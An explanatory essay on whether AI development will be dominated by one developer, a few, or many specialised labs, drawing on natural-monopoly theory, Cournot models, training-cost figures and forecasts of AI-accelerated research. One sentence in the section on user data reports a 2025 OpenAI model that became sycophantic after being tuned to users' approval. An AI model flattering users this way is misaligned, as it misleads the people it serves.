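# Will one AI developer dominate, or will many specialised labs serve separate markets?

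## The question, the companies and the possible outcomes

General-purpose AI models are programs trained on very large collections of text, images and code. They can write, answer questions, draft software and carry out tasks on a computer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, and training them costs so much that only a few such companies exist. Economists use "market structure" to mean the number and size of sellers in a market and how easily newcomers can enter. AI's market structure is still unsettled. The field could narrow to one dominant developer, settle at a few rivals that all sell a general service, or divide among specialised labs, which build mainly for one kind of use, such as coding, law, video or companionship.

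People who only use these products also have a stake in the answer. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes a modest worry for ordinary users, that they will spend hours learning a tool that soon goes out of date. The stakes are higher with agents, which are AI systems that act for a person as well as answering questions. According to Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, early users have had agents book restaurants, compare health insurance plans and register them with new doctors. Colville fears that one company, or a small group, will end up running such agents for everybody. If the agent that picks a user's insurance plan comes from the only serious supplier, an unhappy user has nowhere else to go.

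Free access depends on competition too. Anthropic, which makes Claude, books the computing power its free users consume as a sales and marketing expense, according to 华尔街见闻's article on the company's share prospectus, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. In accounting terms, free users are potential customers the company hopes to win before a rival does. A developer without rivals might well keep a free service and pay for it with advertising, but it could set the terms largely as it liked.

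### Three outcomes

One possible outcome is that a single developer gets so far ahead, or becomes so much cheaper, that it serves most of the market and the others keep only small shares. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at lower total cost than two or more firms could. A town's water supply is the usual example, because a second network of pipes would add great expense without supplying any more water. The cost of training models may push AI towards natural monopoly, but one developer could also come to dominate in other ways. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe a feedback loop in which the lab with the best models uses them to build the next ones faster, and so pulls further ahead, as long as progress does not get harder too quickly. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms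 could absorb their rivals in a railroad-style bust. A firm with more money than its rivals could win that way without any technical lead.

An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers, each large enough to affect the price. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to become one. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted "three, maybe four" players and compared the field with cloud computing, the business of renting out computers in large data centres. He argued that monopolies like Facebook usually grow out of network effects, where each person joins because others already have. Korinek and Vipra agree that network effects are weak in AI, since one ChatGPT user gains little directly when another signs up. But AI has a very high cost of entry. A newcomer with $100 billion would still have to match everything the incumbents know how to do, and if it succeeded,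 profit margins would fall for every company, including its own. Amodei has a stake in this forecast because he runs one of the three or four companies in question.

He also gave a reason why he might be wrong. If AI models learn to produce AI models, that ability could spread through the whole economy and leave no developer with a protected position. Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop also starts with AI that builds AI, but it leads to the opposite outcome. The result depends on whether the leading developer can keep the ability to itself. If it can, its lead grows with each round, but if the methods leak or others rediscover them within months, rivals catch up and more developers compete.

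The case for many specialised labs often rests on analogy. In *No One AI Model Will Rule the World*, Romero (2024) compared AI with the car trade, where a couple with newborn twins and a rich buyer of sports cars want different things, so different brands serve them. He thought labs such as Mistral and Midjourney could stay small as chips, algorithms and data improved and size mattered less. In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, the Substack writer tmychow describes a related scenario in which labs make different technical trade-offs and each ends up with its own niche. One weakness of the car analogy is that a factory cannot quickly turn a family car into a lorry, whereas a developer can adapt one general model to legal work and then to medicine for much less than it cost to build. A specialised lab therefore needs something that the owner of a general model cannot easily copy, such as private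 data or a very close fit with one trade.

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, has invested in at least seven AI labs, including OpenAI and xAI, and tmychow asks whether investors with such portfolios expect several labs to win or just don't know which one will.

Mixtures are possible, and perhaps more likely than any pure case. A few general models could underlie many specialised applications, so that a lawyer and a gamer buy from different companies that both pay the same developer. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts the possible outcomes by how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. If models stay distinct and capital needs stay high, a few very large companies share the profits. If models become interchangeable, AI comes to resemble either crude oil, with a handful of huge producers, or off-patent medicine, with many cheap ones. The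 fourth scenario, "Specialized Frontiers", is a mixture in which general models become largely interchangeable but some developers keep lasting leads in fields where private data and industry ties matter. In all four scenarios, suppliers of chips and computing power do well, and no single company has a monopoly on models.

### Chips, clouds, models and applications

That last point requires some knowledge of the industry's layers. The bottom layer is the chips that do the calculations. Nvidia designs most of the ones AI developers use; Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that it had 98 percent of the market for graphics processors in data centres. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with these chips and rent out the capacity, which developers use to train and run models. The top layer is applications, which turn models into products people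 can use, such as a chat window, a coding tool or a program that searches case law. Most people see only this layer and may not know whose model an application uses.

One company can own several layers, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and puts it into its own search engine and office software. Anthropic trains models and sells applications but relies on other companies for much of the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported from the company's prospectus that nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also compete with Anthropic for users. Counting AI developers would therefore miss some of the differences in bargaining power between these companies.

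### Training a model and running it

Developers have two kinds of cost, training a model and running it. The first and most expensive stage of training is pre-training, in which the developer feeds enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that data well. A much cheaper stage, fine-tuning, then adapts the model to a particular use. Running the model to answer users' requests is called inference. Pre-training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of inference grows with every request.

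Training was already expensive in 2023, when the computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million, by an estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. Amodei, talking to Patel, used much larger figures to explain how a developer can have a profitable product and still lose money. The figures are illustrative, not Anthropic's accounts. In his example, a model cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a $2 billion profit over its life. But the company is also spending $10 billion this year to train the model's successor, so it ends the year $7 billion short ($4 billion in, $11 billion out). A developer that stopped training could therefore look healthy for a while, until customers left for a better model.

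Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so a specialised lab doesn't have to pay for pre-training. It can fine-tune one of these models on records from a single industry and sell the result, spending a small fraction of what a frontier developer spends. The fine-tuned model may not be able to compete with the best general models.

### The developers and what they sell

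As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest public models. A larger group of companies trails them, and some are rich enough to catch up.

| Developer | Best-known models | What it mostly sells |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | ChatGPT subscriptions, and models and agents for businesses |
| Anthropic | Claude | Access for businesses, priced by use, above all for programming |
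| Google | Gemini | Advertising and cloud services, with Gemini built into both |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Grok | A chatbot with close links to the social network X |
| Meta | Llama | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral | Models and support for companies, many of them European |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen | Online retail and cloud services |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi | A chatbot, and access for programmers |
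| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek | Low-priced access for programmers |

Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, but their role as cloud companies that sell other developers' models matters at least as much here. Mistral and the Chinese developers have released many of their models with open weights.

The question concerns three kinds of market, which are enterprise, productivity and consumer entertainment. In the enterprise market, an organisation buys AI for its staff or builds it into its operations, as with Claude Enterprise. Productivity products help one person with their own work or study, as Microsoft's Copilot does when it drafts a document in Word. Consumer entertainment covers products people use for pleasure or company, such as Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. These markets overlap in practice. Anthropic's prospectus calls individuals who subscribe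 to do knowledge work "prosumers", and many people use one ChatGPT account for office reports, homework and idle conversation.

Companies still lean towards one market or another. When Anthropic first filed for its share sale in June 2026, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". Anthropic's revenue fits that description. In the first half of 2026, about 80 percent came from usage-based charges and 20 percent from subscriptions, some of them corporate.

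OpenAI started instead with a hugely popular chatbot and has been moving towards the same customers. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most of its revenue now comes from businesses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). It also sells advertising inside ChatGPT, which reached an annual pace of $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is small beside OpenAI's total revenue, which was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of September. So far, the two companies with the most distinct origins have been converging on one market, which is not what we would expect if labs were settling into separate ones.

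### Measuring concentration

Economists often sum up a market's structure in a single number, the concentration index, or HHI (short for Herfindahl–Hirschman index). The recipe is to square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. Take a market with three firms whose shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

A market with a single firm would have an index of 100², or 10,000, and one with a hundred firms of one percent each would have an index of 100. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share of sales. In the example, the biggest firm has half the sales but contributes about two thirds of the index.

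The result depends heavily on how the market is defined. This is a difficulty with specialised labs, because each could have a monopoly in its own field even when the industry is evenly divided among them. For example, three labs of equal size might sell only coding tools, only legal tools and only video, respectively. If AI counts as one market, the index is about 3,333, a fairly ordinary oligopoly. If coding, law and video count as separate markets, each has an index of 10,000.

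The index also leaves out how easily customers can switch suppliers. Switching is easier for customers who multi-home, which means using or paying for several competing suppliers at once, as a household does when it subscribes to two film services. Technology executives at several Wall Street banks told Axios that they were focused on offering their employees more than one model, and other companies were avoiding long commitments so that they could switch. A seller with half of such a market has less power than one would expect from its share, because its customers already have access to a competitor's model.

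### How OpenAI's lead of 2023 shrank

In 2023, one developer seemed to have won. That September, Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft of their paper, in which they described a market where OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant technological lead and OpenAI had most of the sales. They had to revise that description a year later, because by September 2024, 14 companies had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one.

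The leaderboard rates models the way chess rates players, so the gap in points between two models gives the chance that one will beat the other. In September 2024, OpenAI's best model had 1,316 points and Meta's had 1,266, so OpenAI's had a 57 percent chance of giving the better answer, which is close to even. Its chance against the original GPT-4, which had 1,186 points, was about 68 percent. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, reached third place within 17 months.

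However, the model that the 14 companies had passed was 18 months old by then. OpenAI had released six updates in the meantime and still held first place, but the gap between it and everyone else had closed. Votes on everyday requests may also understate differences that show up only in hard technical work.

Sales moved much more slowly than capability. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose AI products ran on OpenAI's models, together took 69 percent of spending on generative AI, and Korinek and Vipra still saw a significant OpenAI lead in users and revenue a year later. Anthropic first overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic reported $16.96 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Part of that gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic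 includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

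## Economic theory on whether training costs favour one supplier

A single developer could still come to dominate, even though OpenAI's early lead shrank. Korinek and Vipra note that in many digital platform markets, firms entered rapidly and lost heavily for years before a shake-out left one or a few survivors, which then earned monopoly profits. Whether AI follows the same path depends largely on how training costs compare with what customers will pay.

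### The case for natural monopoly

Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, made an early version of the argument that training costs favour one supplier. Training is a fixed cost and the marginal cost of answering another request is low, so the average cost per request falls as the number of requests grows.

Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent to produce. A developer that answers 10 billion requests must recover 10 cents of training cost on each, so its average cost is 11 cents. A developer that answers 100 billion must recover only one cent, so its average cost is 2 cents. At a price of 3 cents, the larger developer makes a profit, while the smaller one never recovers its training cost.

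Economists have an exact condition for natural monopoly. Let C(Q) be the total cost when one firm supplies the quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if splitting the work between two firms always costs more:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

A cost function with this property is called "subadditive". If training a model costs F and answering each request costs c, one firm pays F + c(Q1 + Q2) to answer Q1 + Q2 requests. Two firms splitting those requests pay 2F + c(Q1 + Q2) in total because each has to train a model, so using a single firm saves F, the cost of one training run.

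General models also bring economies of scope, because one pre-trained model can serve many fields. Korinek and Vipra treat fine-tuning as a second fixed cost, which a developer pays once for each field. If pre-training costs 100 units and fine-tuning costs 2 units per field, one developer can cover law, medicine and programming for 106 units, while three labs that each pre-train their own model would spend 306 in total. A specialised lab can avoid the pre-training cost by starting from an open-weight model, but it then depends on other developers to keep releasing good ones.

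Data may add to the advantage of size through a feedback loop in which more users yield more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Narechania adds that the first product in a market gets recent, relevant data from real customers before any competitor does. Scale lowers a developer's costs and the data loop improves its model, and either effect might let one model serve the market better than two. Korinek and Vipra add that users tend to stay with a product they know even if a rival's is slightly better.

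In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) extended the analysis to the chips and cloud services that AI models depend on. They doubt that open-weight models can solve the problem, since anyone who runs one still has to buy from the same few chip and cloud companies.

Narechania conceded in his original article that software's fixed costs, though high compared with its marginal costs, are small next to those of a power plant and an electric grid, so rival software firms waste less by duplicating each other's work. That comparison was fair for most software in 2022, but it is weaker for frontier models, because spending on computing power for the largest ones had roughly tripled every year for 15 years by the time Korinek and Vipra wrote.

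### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, but deny that this is enough to make AI a natural monopoly. They imagine a table-tennis ball factory that costs a lot to build and then makes each ball for almost nothing. If demand exceeds the factory's capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. They note that airlines and power plants also looked like natural monopolies but turned out not to be.

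Data centres resemble factories more closely than models do. A developer that runs out of capacity needs more chips, but it can copy its existing model onto them without paying for another training run.

Their next argument, which is stronger, is that room for competitors depends on how large the fixed cost is compared with demand. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, put the cost of running ChatGPT for all its users at perhaps $5 billion, and give OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 as more than $13 billion. In their view, a market with costs this low relative to revenue does not shut out competitors.

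On these figures, one developer could serve all of ChatGPT's users for $6 billion, while two developers who split the users would spend $7 billion, about 17 percent more. So AI still meets the formal definition of a natural monopoly. But the extra cost is small, and if competition didn't push prices down, $10 billion in revenue would leave $5 billion after running costs, enough for five separate training runs. Goldstein and Salib's real claim is that the market's revenue can support several suppliers, even though one would be cheaper.

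They also argue that the fixed cost keeps falling for anyone willing to stay slightly behind the leader. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training costs halve every eight months. According to the title of an Epoch page they cite elsewhere, training costs for the largest models are doubling every eight months. Both trends can hold because the first is in the cost of reaching a given level of capability and the second is in the cost of the largest models at any given time. At these rates, two years after a frontier model is trained for $1 billion, a fast follower could match it for $125 million, while a new frontier model would cost $8 billion.

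Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek. OpenAI said it spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure leaves out the research that made the low cost possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's training without repeating the research. They argue that the railways would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century.

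Diminishing returns help followers as well. Performance grows as a power law of computing power, so each further gain takes much more computing. For example, if performance rose with the tenth root of computing power, doubling performance would take 1,024 (2^10) times as much computing, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would reach 79 percent of the leader's performance.

How much that helps the follower depends on what customers will pay for the remaining 21 percent. A railway passenger is happy with track as good as last year's. A company that uses AI to find security flaws may care a great deal about having the newest model, because last year's would miss flaws that an attacker's model finds. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reports that open-source models account for 19 percent of enterprise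 usage but only 4 percent of spending. Cheap models that trail the frontier evidently attract many users but little of the spending.

Goldstein and Salib argue that user data is now close to irrelevant because developers have changed how they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. Where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, the developer needs good problems and virtual environments more than records of what users typed. Too much user data can also do harm, they argue. In 2025, OpenAI tuned a model too closely to users' approval, and the model became sycophantic. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again for work that a computer can't simulate. For example, a model learning to be an electrician might have to watch by video and direct a person's hands.

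They add that customers' tastes vary. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and some may pay for both, so even the developer with the lowest costs might not win every customer. Recent history also gives their view some support. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had far more money and computing power than any start-up, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Prices also fell. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it cost $1.25 per million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of input, an eighth of the price they give for its predecessor, o3.

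### How much training costs compared with revenue

Newer figures suggest that the fixed cost of training is much higher relative to revenue than Goldstein and Salib assumed. Menlo Ventures estimates that in 2026 deployed AI brought in $1.70 of revenue for each dollar spent on training. If that ratio applies to all $177 billion that Menlo counts as enterprise spending on deployment, training cost about $104 billion. Goldstein and Salib's figures imply at least $10 of revenue per dollar of training, so Menlo's estimate puts training costs about six times as high relative to revenue.

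The burden of training costs may be even heavier for the developers themselves. Frontier labs received 69 percent of that spending, or about $122 billion. If they also did nearly all the training, they took in only about $1.17 for each dollar they spent on it, and they still had to pay to run their models. But Menlo's total covers only enterprise customers, and the labs also earn money from consumers.

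Most of the difference probably comes from which training costs each estimate includes. Goldstein and Salib count the cost of training one model that is already on sale, while an estimate of all training in a year also includes models that have not been released. Amodei's example from the previous section shows the same gap, with revenue at four times the cost of training the model on sale but only 40% of that year's total training spending.

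Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose money, and attribute this mainly to investment in research and growth. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the investment optional. In his interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel objected that a developer that stopped training would have perhaps two months of profit before a better model took away its margins. If so, training the next model is part of the cost of staying in business. A developer's yearly budget is then the better guide to how many frontier developers a market can support, while the cost of a single older model is a better guide to how many followers it can support.

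Anthropic's reported computing costs can't be used to judge whether training costs favour one supplier, because they combine training models with running them. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that these costs rose to 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the company returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Goldstein and Salib's figures, $6 billion in total costs and $10 billion to $13 billion in revenue, give a similar share of 46 to 60 percent. Running costs grow with the number of customers, so the greater obstacle for a small rival is the cost of training, which it has to pay before it has any customers.

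### When user data tips the market

Economists have long doubted that data feedback loops always produce a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra say that models don't improve mainly through user data, and they cite Joshua Gans's result that the loop can favour the firm that is behind. If the returns to data diminish quickly enough, that firm learns more from its next thousand users than the leader does. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) calls regulators' fears of monopoly "unjustified and overstated".

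*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, January 2026) gives conditions under which the feedback loop between use and model quality would lead one developer to dominate. It simulates a market with four developers. Customers tend to choose the more capable model, but their tastes differ, so the best model doesn't take every sale. Each developer collects data in proportion to its model's use, and combines that data with computing power to improve the model. Old data loses value as people's requests change.

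The outcome depends on the ratio of how efficiently a developer turns usage into training material to how fast that material goes stale. Zhang and Zhang vary this ratio from 0.5 to 2.5 and give one of four developers 10 percent more data than the others at the start. Below about 1.5, the advantage fades and the developers end up with equal shares, for a concentration index of 2,500. Above 1.5, the advantage grows until one developer has the whole market and the index approaches 10,000. This happens without predatory pricing, and breaking up the winner wouldn't help for long because the loop would start again among the resulting companies.

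Zhang and Zhang assume a baseline ratio of 1.2 rather than measuring it from any real developer's data, so we can't tell from their simulation which side of the threshold AI is on. They think newer training methods are pushing the ratio up, while Goldstein and Salib think newer methods have made user data unimportant. They disagree partly because they use "reinforcement learning" to mean different things. Zhang and Zhang mean learning from people's feedback, which a popular product collects in large amounts, whereas Goldstein and Salib mean practice on problems with checkable answers, which a developer can build without any users.

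Coding agents fall between the two. Amodei told Patel that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, improved through quick feedback from Anthropic's own programmers, and that millions of outside users now provide feedback as well. This feedback loop is real, but the early and more important feedback came from staff, and every AI developer employs programmers.

Data isn't the only route to monopoly in this model, so a ratio of 1.2 is less reassuring than it may seem. A lasting difference in research can be enough. In another run of the same simulation, Zhang and Zhang start the four developers as equals and then permanently raise one developer's investment in research by 50 percent. That developer takes nearly the whole market within five years. The model also makes a lagging developer's technology lose value faster, which ought to push the laggard further behind. The formula for the threshold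 instead treats this as helping to keep shares equal, which is hard to interpret. The figure of 1.5 therefore deserves less trust than the general idea that a threshold exists.

### Amodei's case for a few firms

In February 2026, Amodei forecast three or four developers, an outcome between monopoly and open competition. His main reason is the cost of entry, but high costs alone don't explain how several firms could survive. If products are identical and buyers always choose the cheapest, each seller undercuts the others until the price equals the marginal cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. At that price, nobody recovers the fixed cost, so a second firm that foresees this stays out. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that AI was close to Bertrand competition, since prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

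In one of Goldstein and Salib's scenarios for 2045, four developers each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, and competition holds prices to little more than the cost of running the models. Unless training has become very cheap compared with revenue by then, those prices wouldn't cover the cost of training, and some of the four would have to leave the market.

Amodei told Patel that prices need not fall that far. He said that when only a few firms compete, each in its own interest, margins shrink but stay above zero, as in the Cournot equilibrium, which the next part works through. He also expects AI models to differ more from one another than cloud services do, which would soften price competition.

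To show how such a market could be profitable, he described a developer that buys $100 billion of computing power a year and splits it evenly between training and serving customers. The half that serves customers brings in $150 billion, so the developer makes $50 billion in profit. It doesn't put everything into training because each extra training dollar improves the model less than the last, and because investors want revenue.

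Developers have to order computing power a year or two before they know how much customers will want, and Amodei thinks this explains much of their profit or loss in a given year. In his example, a developer buys $100 billion of computing, and each dollar of it used to serve customers brings in $3. If serving customers takes only $30 billion of the computing, revenue is $90 billion, the developer loses $10 billion, and $70 billion of computing is left for training. If it takes $60 billion, revenue is $180 billion and profit is $80 billion, but only $40 billion is left for training. A loss in one year might therefore mean only that the developer expected more demand.

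Amodei's developer earns $3 in revenue for every dollar spent on training, compared with Menlo's figure of $1.70. If we keep his assumption about running costs, revenue of $1.70 would leave a profit of 13 cents after training, and the labs' narrower figure of $1.17 would leave a loss of 22 cents. He would reply that training budgets are still growing very fast, and that companies as well as models will be profitable once the growth slows. He may be right, but then we can't use today's losses to predict how many developers the market will eventually support.

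### How many firms a market can support

In Cournot's 1838 model, each firm chooses how much to supply, and the total supply determines the price. This resembles developers ordering computing power in advance. Suppose the price is P = 10 − Q, where Q is the total supply, and each unit costs 1 to produce.

A firm that supplies one more unit earns the margin on it, P − 1, or 9 − Q. But the extra unit also lowers the price by 1 on everything the firm already sells, so the firm loses an amount equal to its own supply, q. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, at q = 9 − Q. With n identical firms, Q = nq, so each firm supplies 9/(n+1) units and earns a margin of 9/(n+1) on each. Its profit before fixed costs is therefore (9/(n+1))².

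| Number of firms | Price | Profit of each firm before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 20.25 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 5.06 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.25 |

Firms keep entering as long as this profit covers the fixed cost. If training costs 3, the market supports four firms, because four firms would each earn 3.24 and five would each earn 2.25. If training costs 6, it supports two. If training costs 10, it supports one, because two firms would each earn 9 and so lose 1 after paying for training.

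Total cost is lowest with one firm in all three cases, but users can still be better off with several. With a training cost of 3, a monopolist charges 5.50, and buyers' total gain (the most they would have paid minus what they do pay) is about 10.1. Four firms charge 2.80, and buyers gain about 25.9. The four firms together spend 9 more on training than the monopolist, and their combined profit is less than 1, compared with the monopolist's 17.25. The monopolist avoids duplicate training but keeps most of the combined gain to buyers and sellers as profit. That combined gain is slightly higher with one firm than with four (27.4 against 26.9) and highest with two (30).

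Now suppose the market doubles, so that twice as many customers are willing to buy at every price. Each firm's profit before fixed costs doubles to 2 × (9/(n+1))². The effect on the number of firms depends on what happens to training costs.

| Original training cost | Firms in the original market | Firms if the market doubles | Firms if the market and the training cost both double |
|---|---|---|---|
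| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A bigger market can support more firms only if training costs grow more slowly than the market. If they grow faster, the number of firms can fall. For example, if the market doubles while the training cost triples from 3 to 9, the number of firms drops from four to three.

### When training budgets grow with the market

The economist John Sutton built a theory of market structure on the difference between two kinds of sunk cost, which is a cost that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. In some industries technology sets the sunk cost, for instance the price of the smallest efficient factory, and a growing market has room for more firms. In others, firms choose how much to spend because higher spending wins customers. Sutton called these costs endogenous, meaning that competition determines them. As such a market grows, winning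 customers becomes more valuable, so each firm spends more and the market can stay concentrated however large it gets. His best-known examples came from food and drink, where firms compete through advertising.

Frontier training fits the second description well. Developers spend $10 billion on a model to win customers from rivals, not because engineering requires it, and the gain from winning them grows with the market. This weakens Goldstein and Salib's comparison of training costs with demand, because higher demand may itself raise training costs. Fast followers avoid this expense, but only by giving up the customers who insist on the best model.

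Korinek and Vipra describe the same race between costs and demand, though not in Sutton's terms. Rising investment reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while better models enlarge the market. Korinek and Vipra did not know which would happen faster, but they suspect that for some companies investment was already outpacing market growth in 2024. That March, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a developer with its own chatbot, and paid Inflection $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with two other start-ups, Adept and Character.AI.

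Recent growth rates could lead to either more firms or fewer. Menlo's estimate of enterprise spending grew 5.4-fold in a year. If training costs double every eight months, they grow 2.8-fold in a year. In the Cournot example with a training cost of 3, these two rates raise the number of firms from four to six. But Amodei's example has training costs rising tenfold from one model to the next, and if that happened in the same year, the number would fall from four to two. The Cournot example is far too simple to forecast real numbers, but it shows that plausible estimates of growth in training costs differ enough to change whether the number of firms rises or falls.

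### What cost theory cannot settle

The formal definition of natural monopoly is too broad to help much here. Any product with a fixed cost and a constant marginal cost satisfies it, including a video game as well as a water supply. At the other extreme, McNish (2026), writing on the regulation of large technology companies, complains that natural monopoly has become a "unicorn" that people can describe in theory but never find in the real world, and proposes a five-part test for which products the law should treat as natural monopolies. Any useful test must depend on how large the saving from a single supplier is, and whether it outweighs the higher prices and slower improvement that users may get.

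Theory also can't establish whether AI is one market or two. If most customers are content with a six-month-old model, many cheaper followers can compete for them, and the cost of training a frontier model hardly matters. But only companies that can afford that cost can compete if most customers insist on the newest model. Customers could also be divided, with two or three developers selling the best models at a good margin and many others selling slightly older ones for very little. That could happen without any developer specialising in law, medicine or entertainment.

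These models also describe where a market settles but give little indication of how long that takes. In the Cournot example, a firm that can't cover its fixed cost leaves. In practice, investors who expect large profits later can keep an unprofitable developer going for years, as they have with OpenAI, and a rich parent company can do the same. A market that can support only two developers might therefore have five for a long time.

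Finally, the Cournot firms are identical, so the example shows how many would survive, but not which ones or whether today's leader will still be ahead next year. Even in a market with room for only two developers, other firms could keep replacing the current two.

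## Forecasts and release records on whether one lead can last

The most discussed way for one developer to stay ahead is to use AI to do AI research, the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra described. The developer's best model would write code, run experiments and look for better training methods for its next model, and rivals with weaker models could fall further behind in each round.

### How a small lead could grow

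Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three stages. A better model gives the developer more research labour. More labour raises the developer's total research effort, though by less if experiments have to wait for computing power. More effort improves the model again, though by less as good ideas get harder to find.

Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another, and the leader's capability is 2 and the follower's is 1. If growth is steady, each lab doubles its capability every six months. If growth rises with capability, each lab multiplies its capability every six months by one plus its current level, so a lab at 1 doubles and a lab at 2 triples.

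| Months from now | Steady growth: leader, follower | Leader's multiple | Rising growth: leader, follower | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1 | 2 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4, 2 | 2 | 6, 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 8, 4 | 2 | 42, 6 | 7 |
| 18 | 16, 8 | 2 | 1,806, 42 | 43 |

The difference in capability between a leader and a follower can grow rapidly even when the lag in months stays constant. In both scenarios, the follower reaches every level of capability exactly six months after the leader. With steady growth, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower, but with rising growth it is 43 times as capable after 18 months.

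The rising case assumes that each lab does its research with only its own model. If the follower can rent the leader's newest model for its research, its capability also triples in the first six months and then grows sevenfold, so the leader stays only twice as capable. A leader that wants to widen its lead therefore has to keep its best models to itself and give up the revenue from selling them.

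For the loop to keep accelerating progress, research speed also has to grow faster than research difficulty. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes four and a half and the third about 3.4, so progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third more than thirteen, so progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

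Limited computing power may also slow a leader's progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which the speed of discovery grows with the square root of research labour and the square root of computing power for experiments. Ten times as much labour makes discovery only about 3.2 times as fast if computing power stays the same. By the same formula, a rival with a quarter of the leader's research labour can keep pace if it has four times the computing power. A company that owns many chips, such as Google, might therefore stay close to a leader with better models.

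### What forecasters expect

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes the extreme case, in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets so far ahead that nobody else can stop it. This could happen if AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, improves itself quickly enough. The size of the project's advantage would depend on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how well the project can manage without outside suppliers.

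In the same note, which it presents as work in progress, Forethought also allows that AI progress may hit bottlenecks and competitors may soon catch up. In its scenario, governments might end a company's lead even if no rival lab could. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to dominate the world, because the company's own government could monitor it and take it over. Other countries could also threaten to withhold parts needed for chipmaking until they received a copy of the model.

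The best evidence that the loop has started comes from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

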